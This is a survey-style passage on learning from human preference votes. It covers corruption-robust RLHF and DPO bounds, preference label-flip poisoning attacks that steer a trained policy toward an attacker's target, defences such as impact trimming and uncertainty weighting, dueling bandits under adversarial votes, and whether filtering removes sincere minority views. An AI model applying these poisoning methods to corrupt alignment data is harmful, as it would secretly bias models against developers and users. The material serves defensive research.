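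Weak coverage lets an attacker concentrate on the few data points that matter. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) demonstrates this for numerical rewards with an environment that branches into many end points. The data cover the end points equally, and rewards are rare. An attacker can erase every reward recorded at the best end point, so that a different one looks best. No policy can do well both in this environment and in one where the other end point really is best. The unavoidable loss is proportional to ε times the number of end points. When the agent has many steps and 1% of the data is corrupted, the loss is at least about 4% of the largest possible reward with 16 end points, and 16% with 64.

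For votes, Mandal and colleagues prove upper bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the target. The table shows how these bounds grow with ε and omits all other factors.

| What the data must cover | Growth of the bound | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction (uniform coverage) | ε · exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.086 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| The target policy's directions, plus a condition on its average features | √ε | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
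| The target policy's directions (relative condition number) | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Under the weakest condition, halving the error requires reducing corruption by a factor of 16. At ε = 1%, uniform coverage barely improves on the √ε bound, and its benefit becomes noticeable only when corruption is much rarer.

The rate ε^(1/4) arises in two stages. Without uniform coverage, the reinforcement learning algorithm estimates a policy's value with an error f of order √ε. The search for the least favourable weights then estimates a slope from these values at two nearby points. If the values are off by f and the points are a distance μ apart, the slope is off by about f/μ. Moving the points further apart reduces this error but averages the slope over a wider stretch, which adds an error of order μ. Choosing μ ≈ √f minimises the total error, which is then of order √f, or ε^(1/4).

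Mandal and colleagues remove the second stage with a new algorithm that also returns the average features of the policy it finds. Because the reward is linear, these averages are the slope, so the method gets the slope without dividing by a small distance, and the error stays at √ε. The algorithm also requires a limit on how far the target policy's average features lie from what the data can represent. In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, a low relative condition number is enough for √ε, so the ε^(1/4) rate may reflect the search method more than any real limit.

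The bounds also assume enough data for corruption to be the main source of error. With ten features and 1% corruption, this requires on the order of 100 billion pairs for the ε^(1/4) result and 100 million for the √ε result, even ignoring the constants and the dependence on H. The HH-RLHF dataset has 160,000 pairs. Mandal and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in a large grid world and left tests on language models to future work.

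### Several agents

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that share an environment, such as self-driving cars. Each comparison comes with one vote per agent. The goal is a joint policy close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The error measure, the Nash gap, is the sum of what each agent could still gain from such a change.

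With uniform coverage, the Nash gap is almost proportional to ε, as in the single-agent case, and proportional to the number of agents. Under weaker coverage, data on the equilibrium alone are not enough, because the developer must also know what each agent would get by deviating from it. If the data cover one equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent, the gap is of order √ε. Finding a Nash equilibrium can take an impractical amount of computation, so Nika and colleagues also give a faster algorithm for a looser kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal. Its error is also of order √ε.

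### Reversed votes in DPO

In DPO, false votes directly affect the policy. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who can reverse existing votes but cannot add votes or edit answers. The attacker wants to bring the trained policy close to a chosen target with as few reversals as possible. The paper analyses log-linear policies, in which an answer's probability is proportional to exp(θ·ψ). Here ψ lists fixed features of the prompt and answer, and training changes only θ.

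In a test on 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of Reddit votes, reversing seven comparisons (14%) moved the policy 0.224 away from the one trained on the original votes and left it 0.012 from the attacker's target. Yang, Xu and Lai had constructed the target from a known set of seven reversals, so the experiment does not show that seven would be enough for an arbitrary target.

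Yang, Xu and Lai prove that the number of reversals needed grows at least in proportion to how strongly the original votes pull the policy away from the target. They also give conditions under which no set of K reversals can succeed. A large dataset does not by itself protect against the attack. According to *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), an attacker can cut the number of reversals most when the votes far outnumber the reward model's features, because many votes then carry overlapping information.

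### Trimming votes by their possible impact

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that limits the influence of the votes whose reversal would do the most damage. A vote's surprise before and after a reversal adds up to 1, so in a log-linear policy the reversal changes the vote's contribution to the gradient with respect to θ by a fixed amount. That amount is β times the difference between the two answers' features, where β is the DPO setting that controls how closely the policy stays to a reference policy. The size of this change is called the vote's impact. It is the same whichever answer won, so the developer can calculate it before training without knowing which votes are false.

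Hard trimming removes the K votes with the largest impact. Soft trimming keeps them at reduced weight. In the main experiments, this weight rises from 9% for the vote with the largest impact to nearly 100% for the K-th. Unlike trimmed likelihood, trimming by impact does not depend on who won, so it does not exaggerate honest majorities. However, it removes or downweights comparisons between very different answers, which are often the most informative.

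The guarantee covers every possible set of up to K reversals among N votes. Let S be the sum of the K largest impacts and δ the next largest. With hard trimming, the average push on θ differs from that of ordinary DPO on honest votes by at most

(S + Kδ)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

If training also stays in a bounded region where the loss has curvature at least μ, then the distance between θ and where it would have been under honest votes is at most this amount divided by μ, however long training lasts.

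This bound does not show that trimming is better than plain DPO. Reversing K votes under plain DPO changes the average push by at most S/N, which is always smaller than the bound for trimming. Yang, Xu and Lai acknowledge that their theorem does not rank the methods, so the evidence for trimming comes from the experiments.

The experiments used 160,000 training votes from SHP, with features from a small, frozen text-embedding model. The attacker reversed 30% of the votes, which Yang, Xu and Lai describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each trained policy and the policy that plain DPO learns from the honest votes, averaged over 5,000 prompts with 100 candidate answers each. Zero means the two policies are identical. The divergence does not measure answer quality.

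| Method | Honest votes | 30% reversed at random | 30% with the largest impact reversed | 30% reversed to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Hard trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Hard trimming with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft trimming with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
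| R-DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trimming barely helps against random reversals. Only about 30% of the votes it removes are false, the same share as in the whole dataset, and the gain from hard trimming is no larger than the variation between runs. R-DPO does four times better than plain DPO, but it was given the true reversal rate.

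Hard trimming works best when the attacker reverses the votes with the largest impact, because it then removes exactly the false votes. The remaining divergence of 0.018 comes entirely from the loss of data.

The targeted attack is a more realistic threat, and against it both kinds of trimming did worse than plain DPO. Only 42% of the reversed votes were among those with the largest impact. R-DPO did far worse than trimming. At a 30% reversal rate, its correction magnifies a vote's influence by up to 1.75 times. This relies on random errors canceling out, but these false votes all served the same target.

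The penalty in the table grows with the distance between θ and its value in the reference policy. Against the targeted attack, it reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and hard trimming reduced it only slightly further, to 0.118. The attacker's target favoured the penalty because it was the mirror image of the honest policy on the far side of the reference, so any method that stayed near the reference would do fairly well. WDPO, which also penalizes distance from the reference, had almost the same divergence with and without an attack.

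### Choosing K

The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of reversals, which a defender would rarely know. Setting K too high hurts performance. When every vote was honest but K was 48,000 (30% of the data), the divergence was 0.018 for hard trimming and 0.007 for soft trimming.

Yang, Xu and Lai also tested the choice of K on smaller samples of 6,000 votes from each of SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, with 20% of the votes reversed by a targeted attack. They tried values from 0 to 32% of the votes and selected the value that brought the policy closest to the honest policy, which a real defender would not have. Without the penalty, the best K was 0, meaning no trimming, in 16 of 18 runs. With the penalty, it was 32% in 15 of 18 runs. The best K is therefore a poor guide to how many votes are false.

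Defences can also do more harm than a small attack. With 5% of the votes reversed in the HH-RLHF sample, plain DPO had a divergence of 0.015, while all the methods with a penalty had 0.039. At 30% the penalty helped, lowering the divergence from 0.120 to 0.072, and adding trimming changed the result by at most 0.001. These divergences are computed over two answers per prompt instead of 100, so they are not on the same scale as those in the table.

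The theory and these experiments cover policies that adjust weights on fixed features. When DPO trains a whole language model, the effect of reversing a vote changes during training, so a developer cannot rank the votes by this effect once at the start. The only nonlinear policy Yang, Xu and Lai have tried is small and also uses fixed features.

### Measuring poisoning in larger models

Average scores can miss a targeted attack. *TPO* (2026), another distributionally robust version of DPO, reverses between 10% and 40% of the training votes in a benchmark about emotions and measures how often the trained model prefers the right answer on unaltered test votes. This is a sensible test of general damage, but in the praise example a model could score 99% of the attainable accuracy and still flatter every user.

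*DPOison-VL* (2026) tests how poisoned votes affect models that answer questions about images. It measures targeted damage by the attack success rate, which is the share of new target images for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. It measures general damage by the model's accuracy on ordinary images and its scores on two public question-answering benchmarks. A developer who checks only the ordinary images and the benchmarks could approve a model that gives the attacker's answer on target images.

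## Learning from live comparisons under a corruption budget

A system that collects votes while it runs can choose what to ask next, unlike a developer with a fixed dataset, but its users have to put up with every weak option it shows. Researchers call this the dueling bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. In each of T rounds, the system picks two of K options, shows them to someone and learns only which one the person preferred.

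The performance measure is regret, the total loss from not showing the best option. Suppose A beats every other option more than half the time. The gap Δ of another option is A's chance of beating it, minus 1/2. If A beats B 60% of the time and C 80% of the time, B has a gap of 0.1 and C a gap of 0.3. A round's regret is the average gap of the two options shown, so showing B with C gives a regret of 0.2 and showing A with B gives 0.05. Showing A with itself gives zero regret, but the vote carries no information.

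When all votes are honest, a good system needs about (log T)/Δ² comparisons between A and a weaker option to establish with confidence that A is better. Each comparison adds regret proportional to Δ, so the option's total regret is of order (log T)/Δ. This total grows very slowly with T, so the average regret per round tends to zero.

### Thirty-four false votes

The corruption budget comes from ordinary bandits, in which the system shows one option at a time and sees a numerical reward. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, were motivated by click fraud. For example, a bot can search repeatedly to make an advertisement appear but never click on it, so that a competitor's advertisement looks better. They measure the corruption in a round by the largest change the adversary makes to any option's reward, and define the total corruption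 C as the sum over all rounds.

An attacker's corruption budget is very effective when used early against systems that discard options. Suppose a system compares A and B and permanently drops one of them when its win rate falls below 1/2 by more than √(log T/n), where n is the number of duels so far. With T equal to one million and honest votes, it drops B after about 1,380 duels, for a total regret of about 69. But if the attacker makes A lose every duel from the start, the system drops A after 56 duels. This takes only about 34 reversed votes, since A would have lost the other duels anyway. The system then shows B for the rest of the million rounds, for a total regret of nearly 100,000.

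Lykouris and colleagues protect against this by running several copies of the elimination method in parallel. The fast copies decide early but tolerate little corruption. The slow copies run in only a small random share of the rounds, so they receive a small share of the false rewards. If an attacker corrupts 1,000 rounds, a copy that runs in one round out of 1,000 is exposed to about one of them. When a slow copy discards an option, the faster copies must discard it too.

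The system does not need to know C, but the regret bound multiplies C by K and by the sum of 1/Δ over the weaker options. In 2019, Anupam Gupta, Tomer Koren and Kunal Talwar reduced that product to a term proportional to K·C, using a method that never completely eliminates an option.

### Corrupted duels

Dueling bandits are harder than ordinary bandits because a comparison between two weak options adds regret and may give no information about the best one. *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) shows that existing dueling methods can suffer regret proportional to T after corruption of only order log T/Δ_min, where Δ_min is the smallest gap.

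Their own method keeps one option, the anchor, as its current guess at the best. In each round it draws a random challenger to face the anchor, and it never removes an option from the draw. It draws options with smaller estimated gaps more often, so an option with an estimated gap of 0.1 gets nine times as many duels as one with 0.3. A challenger becomes the anchor as soon as it leads their head-to-head record.

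In the earlier example, A would start 56 votes behind B. Because A wins 60% of honest duels, it gains on average one vote on B every five duels, and would retake the lead after about 280 more. The method also estimates gaps from only the latest stretch of rounds, which is typically longer than the one before, so early false votes eventually stop affecting the estimates.

The regret bound has a term for honest votes and a corruption term of order K²C/Δ_min, and the system doesn't need to know C. Only false votes on duels that involve the best option count towards C. But with K = 10 and Δ_min = 0.1, each false vote adds 1,000 to the bound before constants, so 1,000 false votes make it useless over a million rounds. The prescribed constants are also too large for practical use. With ten options, the first stretch lasts more than a million rounds, during which the method draws all challengers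 equally often.

### Two players and one duel

Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, obtain a much better bound with a simpler method. Two players, each running its own ordinary bandit algorithm, each pick one of the options in a duel. A player's loss is 1 if its option loses and 0 if it wins. They prove that the expected regret of the duels is the average of the two players' expected regrets, so results for ordinary bandits also apply to duels.

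Standard bandit algorithms for honest data do not work here, because each player's chance of winning depends on the other's changing choices. Saha and Gaillard therefore use an algorithm by Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin that makes no assumption about how the losses arise, yet does nearly as well as specialised methods when the losses follow a fixed pattern. It gives every option some chance of being picked and lowers that chance as the option's estimated losses add up. To avoid underestimating the losses of rarely shown options, it divides each loss by the probability of picking that option, so a loss by an option with a 5% chance counts as 20.

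The same algorithm, with the same settings, has three guarantees. For ten options, nine of which have a gap of 0.1, and one million rounds, they are:

- **Honest votes:** expected regret is at most about 6,100.
- **Corrupted votes:** the bound rises by 2C, so 1,000 false votes raise it to about 8,100.
- **Arbitrary preferences that may change every round:** expected regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1, or about 12,650.

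Always showing a weaker option would give a regret of 100,000. If an attacker controls the votes, the last guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because its regret is defined by the preferences that produced the votes, even if they are false. All three guarantees apply to average regret, so a single run can do worse.

The target also matters when preferences are arbitrary. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2021) measures regret against the Borda winner, the option with the best average record against all the others. It proves that the lowest achievable regret is of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithms. For ten options and a million rounds, this expression is about 21,500, compared with about 3,200 for √(KT). Finding the Borda winner requires duels against weak options too, and showing those adds regret.

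### Weighting votes by uncertainty

The methods above treat options as a fixed list. A system that answers prompts has new options in every round, so it has to learn from features of the options. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) assumes that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their rewards, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Here C is the number of reversed votes, and regret is the total shortfall in reward of the two answers shown.

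Their attacker is stronger than the one in Agarwal and colleagues' model, which sees the outcome of every possible duel but not which pair the system will show. This attacker sees the pair and the honest vote before deciding whether to reverse the vote, which is closer to how a dishonest leaderboard visitor reads both answers before voting. Choosing pairs at random doesn't protect against this attacker, because it acts after the pair is chosen.

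Di and colleagues protect the estimate by giving less weight to votes on comparisons about which the system knows little. Let x be the difference between the two answers' features, and let Σ measure how much information the earlier votes provide in each direction. The uncertainty of the comparison is √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), the square root of the quantity that gave the effective resistance in the influence formula. The weight is

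w = min(1, α/√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x)), with α = √d/(C√κ)

where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into win probabilities.

For a comparison that differs by one unit of a single feature, the weight is roughly √(dn)/C, up to a maximum of 1, where n is the total weight of earlier votes on that feature. With d = 10 features and C = 1,000, a vote gets a weight of about 0.1 when n = 1,000 and full weight once n reaches about 100,000. Like trimming by impact, this weighting does not depend on which answer won, so it does not exaggerate honest majorities.

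With these weights, each reversed vote adds at most α to the estimate's error, measured so that errors in well-covered directions count for more. Together, C reversed votes therefore add at most αC = √(d/κ), which is no larger than the error from chance alone.

In each round, the system shows the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus an uncertainty bonus. The bonus makes the system try comparisons it has little information about, which would otherwise keep their low weights.

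### Why regret grows in proportion to C

The regret of this method is at most of order

(d√T + dC)/κ

up to logarithms. Di and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in general, and the argument for the dC term is short.

Suppose one of ten options beats each of the others 75% of the time, and the other nine are equally good. Whenever the best option appears, the attacker replaces the vote with a coin toss, stopping after 1,000 replacements. Until then, every vote is a fair coin toss, so the votes give no information about which option is best.

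After 2,500 rounds the system has filled 5,000 places, so at most five options can have appeared 1,000 times. If the best option is one of the other five, the system has learned nothing about it. At least 4,000 of the 5,000 places have gone to worse options, and each of these loses 0.25 in reward, so the total regret is at least 1,000. If the attacker can corrupt 2,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, the wasted rounds and the regret both double. The argument uses as many options as there are features, which explains the factor d.

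The table shows the two parts of the bound for a million rounds and ten features, leaving out κ, constants and logarithms.

| Reversed votes (C) | Share of all votes | d√T | dC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Below √T = 1,000 reversed votes, corruption adds little to the regret from learning without corruption, but above that it causes most of the regret. If attackers reverse a fixed share of the votes, C grows in proportion to T, and the average regret per round never reaches zero, however long the system runs.

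For the Bradley–Terry curve, the factor 1/κ is about 10 if no reward difference exceeds 2, which gives the better option at most an 88% chance of winning, and about 400 if differences can reach 6. Di and colleagues give a second version for this curve that removes 1/κ from the √T term, because a good system soon compares mostly close options, where the curve is steep. The corruption term still contains 1/κ, since the attacker can wait for lopsided pairs, and the new bound has an extra term proportional to 1/κ². With ten features and no corruption, the bound after a million rounds falls from about 95,000 to 20,000 if differences stay within 2. If they can reach 6, the extra term outweighs the gain until there have been more than a billion rounds.

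### Efficiency or robustness

The weights depend on C, the number of reversed votes, which operators of live systems don't know. Di and colleagues suggest choosing a tolerance to use instead. The bound then holds with the tolerance in place of C, as long as the true number of reversed votes is below the tolerance. Above it, there is no useful guarantee.

A tolerance of √T at most roughly doubles the bound for honest votes. Guarding against 10,000 reversed votes in a million rounds raises the bound about elevenfold, from 10,000 to 110,000, even if every vote is honest. This trade-off is unavoidable against an attacker who sees each pair before corrupting the vote. Jiafan He and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for ordinary bandits, no method can be nearly optimal on honest data and still keep regret below order T when C is of order √T or more.

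Saha and Gaillard avoid choosing a tolerance because their attacker does not see the pair. Their C is also defined differently, so their 2C is not directly comparable with the dC of Di and colleagues. An attacker who wants A to lose whichever opponent it meets must reverse A's wins in up to nine possible duels per round. Every reversal adds to C, although the system shows at most one of those duels.

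### Errors that fade as people learn

*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies voters who are still finding out what they like and whose errors shrink over time. In round t, an error shifts the perceived difference in value between the two options by at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1 and a smaller ρ means faster improvement. By round 10,000, this bound falls to a hundredth of its initial value if ρ = 0.5, and to a tenth if ρ = 0.75.

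These errors are much milder than reversed votes. An error of 0.1 on an even pair changes the chance of a win from 50% to only 52.5% under the Bradley–Terry curve. One would expect learning to be easier, but Cheng and colleagues prove that regret can still be at least of order

d · max(√T, T^ρ)

even if the system knows ρ. The total error is of order T^ρ, so this has the same form as the bound for arbitrary corruption, with T^ρ in place of C. For a million rounds, errors with ρ = 0.5 do not raise the order of the regret. With ρ = 0.75, T^ρ is about 32 times √T, although by the end the error in each vote is only about 3% of its initial size.

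Cheng and colleagues say only that this "hints" that fading errors are no easier to handle than deliberate attacks. They study options that vary continuously, such as points in a space of possible recommendations, and a value function with a single peak. The earlier lower bounds concern fixed lists of options or rewards that are linear in the features. It remains open whether arbitrary corruption is strictly harder than fading errors in the setting Cheng and colleagues study.

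There is also a method that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when ρ is known. It adjusts its choice step by step, using votes to estimate which direction people prefer, and never has to list all the options.

### Votes that arrive late

A rating for a meal may arrive days after the order, and by then the system has made many more recommendations. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) extends uncertainty weighting to votes that arrive late. Its method also handles features that are visible only after the choice, such as how hot the food was on arrival, by learning to predict them from features available beforehand.

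Its regret is at most of order d(√T + C + D), where D is the average delay if delays are random and the square root of the total delay if an adversary chooses them. Suppose votes arrive 100 rounds late on average over a million rounds. With random delays, D = 100, which is small next to √T = 1,000, the term for learning from honest votes. With adversarial delays, the total is 100 million and D = 10,000, ten times √T.

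The effects of C and D add in the bound, although Oh describes the combined effect of corruption and delay as multiplicative, arguing that a false vote has more influence when few others have arrived. A lower bound for the case without hidden features shows that the dC term is necessary. It also matches the delay term up to a factor of √d when an adversary sets the delays.

### What the system must know

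The table compares the guarantees, again without constants and logarithms. The sum in the row for ordinary bandits runs over the weaker options.

| Method | What the attacker sees before acting | Cost of corruption | What the system must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues (ordinary bandits) | All rewards, but not the option chosen | K·C·Σ(1/Δ) | Nothing about C |
| Agarwal and colleagues | All outcomes, but not the pair chosen | K²C/Δ_min | Nothing about C |
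| Saha and Gaillard | As above | 2C | Nothing about C |
| Di and colleagues | The pair and the vote | dC/κ | C or an upper limit on it |
| Cheng and colleagues | The pair | d·T^ρ | The rate ρ |
| Oh | The pair and the vote | dC | Budgets for corruption and delay, but not the type of delay |

A site cannot determine C from its votes. The certificates of Khosravi and Huo avoid this problem by giving the amount of corruption a claim could withstand, but they do not determine which pair to show next.

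The experiments give little idea of how these methods would perform against real attackers. Saha and Gaillard simulated votes on ten options and reversed 20% or 40% of them at random. Their method had the lowest regret of the five they compared, but all five did much worse as more votes were reversed. Random reversals are a mild test because they make the best option harder to find but do not steer the system towards a particular wrong answer. Di and colleagues tried several kinds of adversarial feedback on synthetic data and report lower regret than earlier dueling methods. Cheng and colleagues also tested their theory in simulations.

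## When the votes trimmed as outliers are sincere minority views

A corruption budget counts false votes, and trimming discards the votes that fit the ranking worst. Both treat a vote against the consensus as probably wrong. But people also vote against the consensus because they want something different.

### One formula for vandals and minorities

Huber's mixture draws each vote from (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the distribution of honest votes and Q can be any distribution. The same formula describes a crowd in which everyone is honest but a share ε of people have different tastes, if their votes follow Q and everyone else's follow P. The votes alone therefore cannot show whether that share consists of vandals or a sincere minority. For example, the reverse voters of Suh and colleagues vote exactly as a sincere group with the opposite preferences would.

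If Q puts every vote on one contest, the votes are more likely to come from a campaign than from sincere opinion. But an attacker can avoid suspicion by voting as a person with different tastes would.

Suppose 80% of voters choose A over B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% choose B with probability 0.9. A then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the votes. The table shows the score gap between A and B under several ways of treating 100 such votes.

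| Treatment | A's record | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every vote | 74–26 | 1.05 |
| Keep only the majority's choice among three random voters | 83% | 1.60 |
| Keep only the majority's choice among five random voters | 89% | 2.05 |
| Trim the least likely 20% | 74–6 | 2.51 |
| Count only the 80 who favour A | 72–8 | 2.20 |
| Count only the 20 who favour B | 2–18 | −2.20 |

Trimming removes 20 of B's 26 votes and leaves a gap wider than the majority's own, because eight of B's votes came from majority voters who happened to choose B, and trimming discards about six of those too. If the 20 voters are vandals, the right gap is 2.2, so trimming is off by 0.3 and keeping every vote is off by 1.15. If they are sincere and the site wants to know how often its visitors prefer A, keeping every vote is right and trimming is off by almost 1.5.

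Filtering can also reverse the order of two items. Suppose the same 100 people compare C with D. The 80 prefer D by 44 votes to 36, and the 20 prefer C by 18 votes to 2, so C wins 54–46. If the site first removes the 20 voters who agree least with the rest, D wins 44–36.

### Detecting two groups in anonymous votes

Anonymous votes can sometimes reveal that two groups exist. If the groups have separate Bradley–Terry scores for n items, the unknowns are n − 1 score gaps for each group and the size of the smaller group, or 2n − 1 in total. The votes provide one win rate per pair, or n(n − 1)/2. Four items give six win rates for seven unknowns, while five items give ten for nine. Fang and colleagues report that *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) proves that five or more items are enough for almost every combination of scores if people compare every pair.

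The proof assumes that the win rates are known exactly, but in practice the evidence for a second group is weak. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 1, 0 and −1 for 80% of voters and −1, 0 and 1 for the rest. Then A beats B in 64% of all votes, B beats C in 64%, and A beats C in 73%. If all voters shared one set of scores, the first two win rates would imply that A beats C in 76% of votes. Detecting this three-point difference at two standard errors takes about 2,400 votes on each pair. Even then, a single group whose preferences don't quite follow the Bradley–Terry model could produce the same difference.

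A successful separation gives the analyst two rankings and the size of each group, but it does not show whether the smaller group's votes are sincere.

### The case for filtering

Some votes express no preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that developers should establish whether a vote expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no opinion but answered anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

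Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four kinds, each with its own remedy:

- **Non-attitudes** carry no information. An annotator who gives wildly different ratings to a routine greeting is an example, and the developer should drop those ratings or reduce their weight.
- **Constructed preferences** are opinions that people form on the spot, so they shift with the wording or order of the question. They carry some information, and better questions would improve them.
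- **Measurement artifacts** come from a faulty question, for example when one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.
- **Genuine preferences** stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings, and developers should keep them even when they conflict.

In tests on two datasets, annotators' inconsistency tended in a particular direction rather than being random. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These reversals do not show that the filtered verdicts are better, because removing any group of annotators leaves fewer judgements per prompt, and some verdicts would change by chance.

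Careless workers also exist, and in large numbers they make simple ranking methods much less accurate. A developer who wants to remove only indisputable errors can use a very narrow filter. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes labels that contradict the preference they accompany, which would include a higher grade for the rejected answer than for the preferred one. It keeps labels that differ only in degree, as when one annotator grades a pair "good" and "normal" and another grades it "good" and "bad". This filter is unlikely to remove sincere minority views, but it also misses every careless vote that happens to be consistent.

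### The case for keeping dissent

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish annotation errors, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, from what they call human label variation, which is legitimate disagreement. They argue that developers should preserve this variation as an end in itself ("Selbstzweck" in German) because it embodies human pluralism, whether or not it improves a model's performance. Higher accuracy from filtered data would therefore not refute them. They accept that preserving variation requires more money and computation, and that separating it from error remains difficult.

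Their claim that most disagreement is legitimate relies partly on *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which studied two sets of pairwise votes on language model answers. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs and disagreed in substance on 39% of them. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the answers in each of 12,000 pairs and disagreed in substance on 24%. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement.

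Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. In one disputed pair, about whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may have missed, contributed to 14% of disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These shares depend on judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the causes independently (Cohen's κ was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

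Reward models trained on the majority's choices hide disagreements among annotators. On HelpSteer2, one such model predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two answers when the annotators agreed, and 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A policy trained on these rewards would learn to favor one side's answer almost as strongly as if everyone agreed.

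A pairwise vote also hides whether the losing answer was acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Hidden Consensus* with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia in 1963. For each prompt in the study, three of the 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most of the prompt's participants accepted.

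However, that 79% is weak evidence of distinct cultural views. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce the same pattern in about 80% of prompts. The study still shows that a losing answer is often acceptable, which a forced choice between two answers cannot record.

### What spam filters remove

To find out whether filters remove spammers or dissenters, researchers need data that still contain known spammers, but most dataset creators delete them. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found two suitable. In DICES-350, 123 people rated the same 350 items for harmful language, and the creators had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. In a survey of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 207 people answered 16 opinion questions, and 40 of them were spammers.

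Fleisig and colleagues scored each rater with three common methods and removed the lowest scorers. MACE estimates how often each rater tries to answer correctly instead of following a personal spam pattern. CrowdTruth measures each rater's agreement with the others and adjusts for ambiguous items. The third method averages Cohen's κ between a rater and each of the others.

On the survey, none of the methods classified raters more accurately than a rule that removes nobody, which is right about 81% of the time. On DICES-350, MACE and Cohen's κ did better than that rule when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, with the best results at 2% to 4%. When the methods removed more raters, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine raters, and the variety of opinions usually shrank, fastest with CrowdTruth.

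Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters. On DICES-350 that means at most six people, so at least 13 of the 19 spammers remain. The filters perform poorly because most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the few who stood out did so by giving nearly the same answer every time. Filters that look for disagreement miss these repetitive raters. For example, if 70% of genuine raters would call each item safe, someone who always answers "safe" agrees with a random genuine rater 70% of the time, while two genuine raters agree with each other only 58% of the time.

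The result only partly applies to pairwise votes, because a test for side bias catches voters who always click left. The closer parallel is an attacker who follows the public ranking except when voting on one favoured model. The study also covers only two datasets, and their creators identified the spammers partly from the ratings, so some dissenters may have been mislabelled as spammers.

### The same words, opposite labels

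Explanations can help distinguish a misreading from a disagreement. In HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found disagreement on about half of the posts. Of 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels, so all three workers saw harm in them but differed on its severity.

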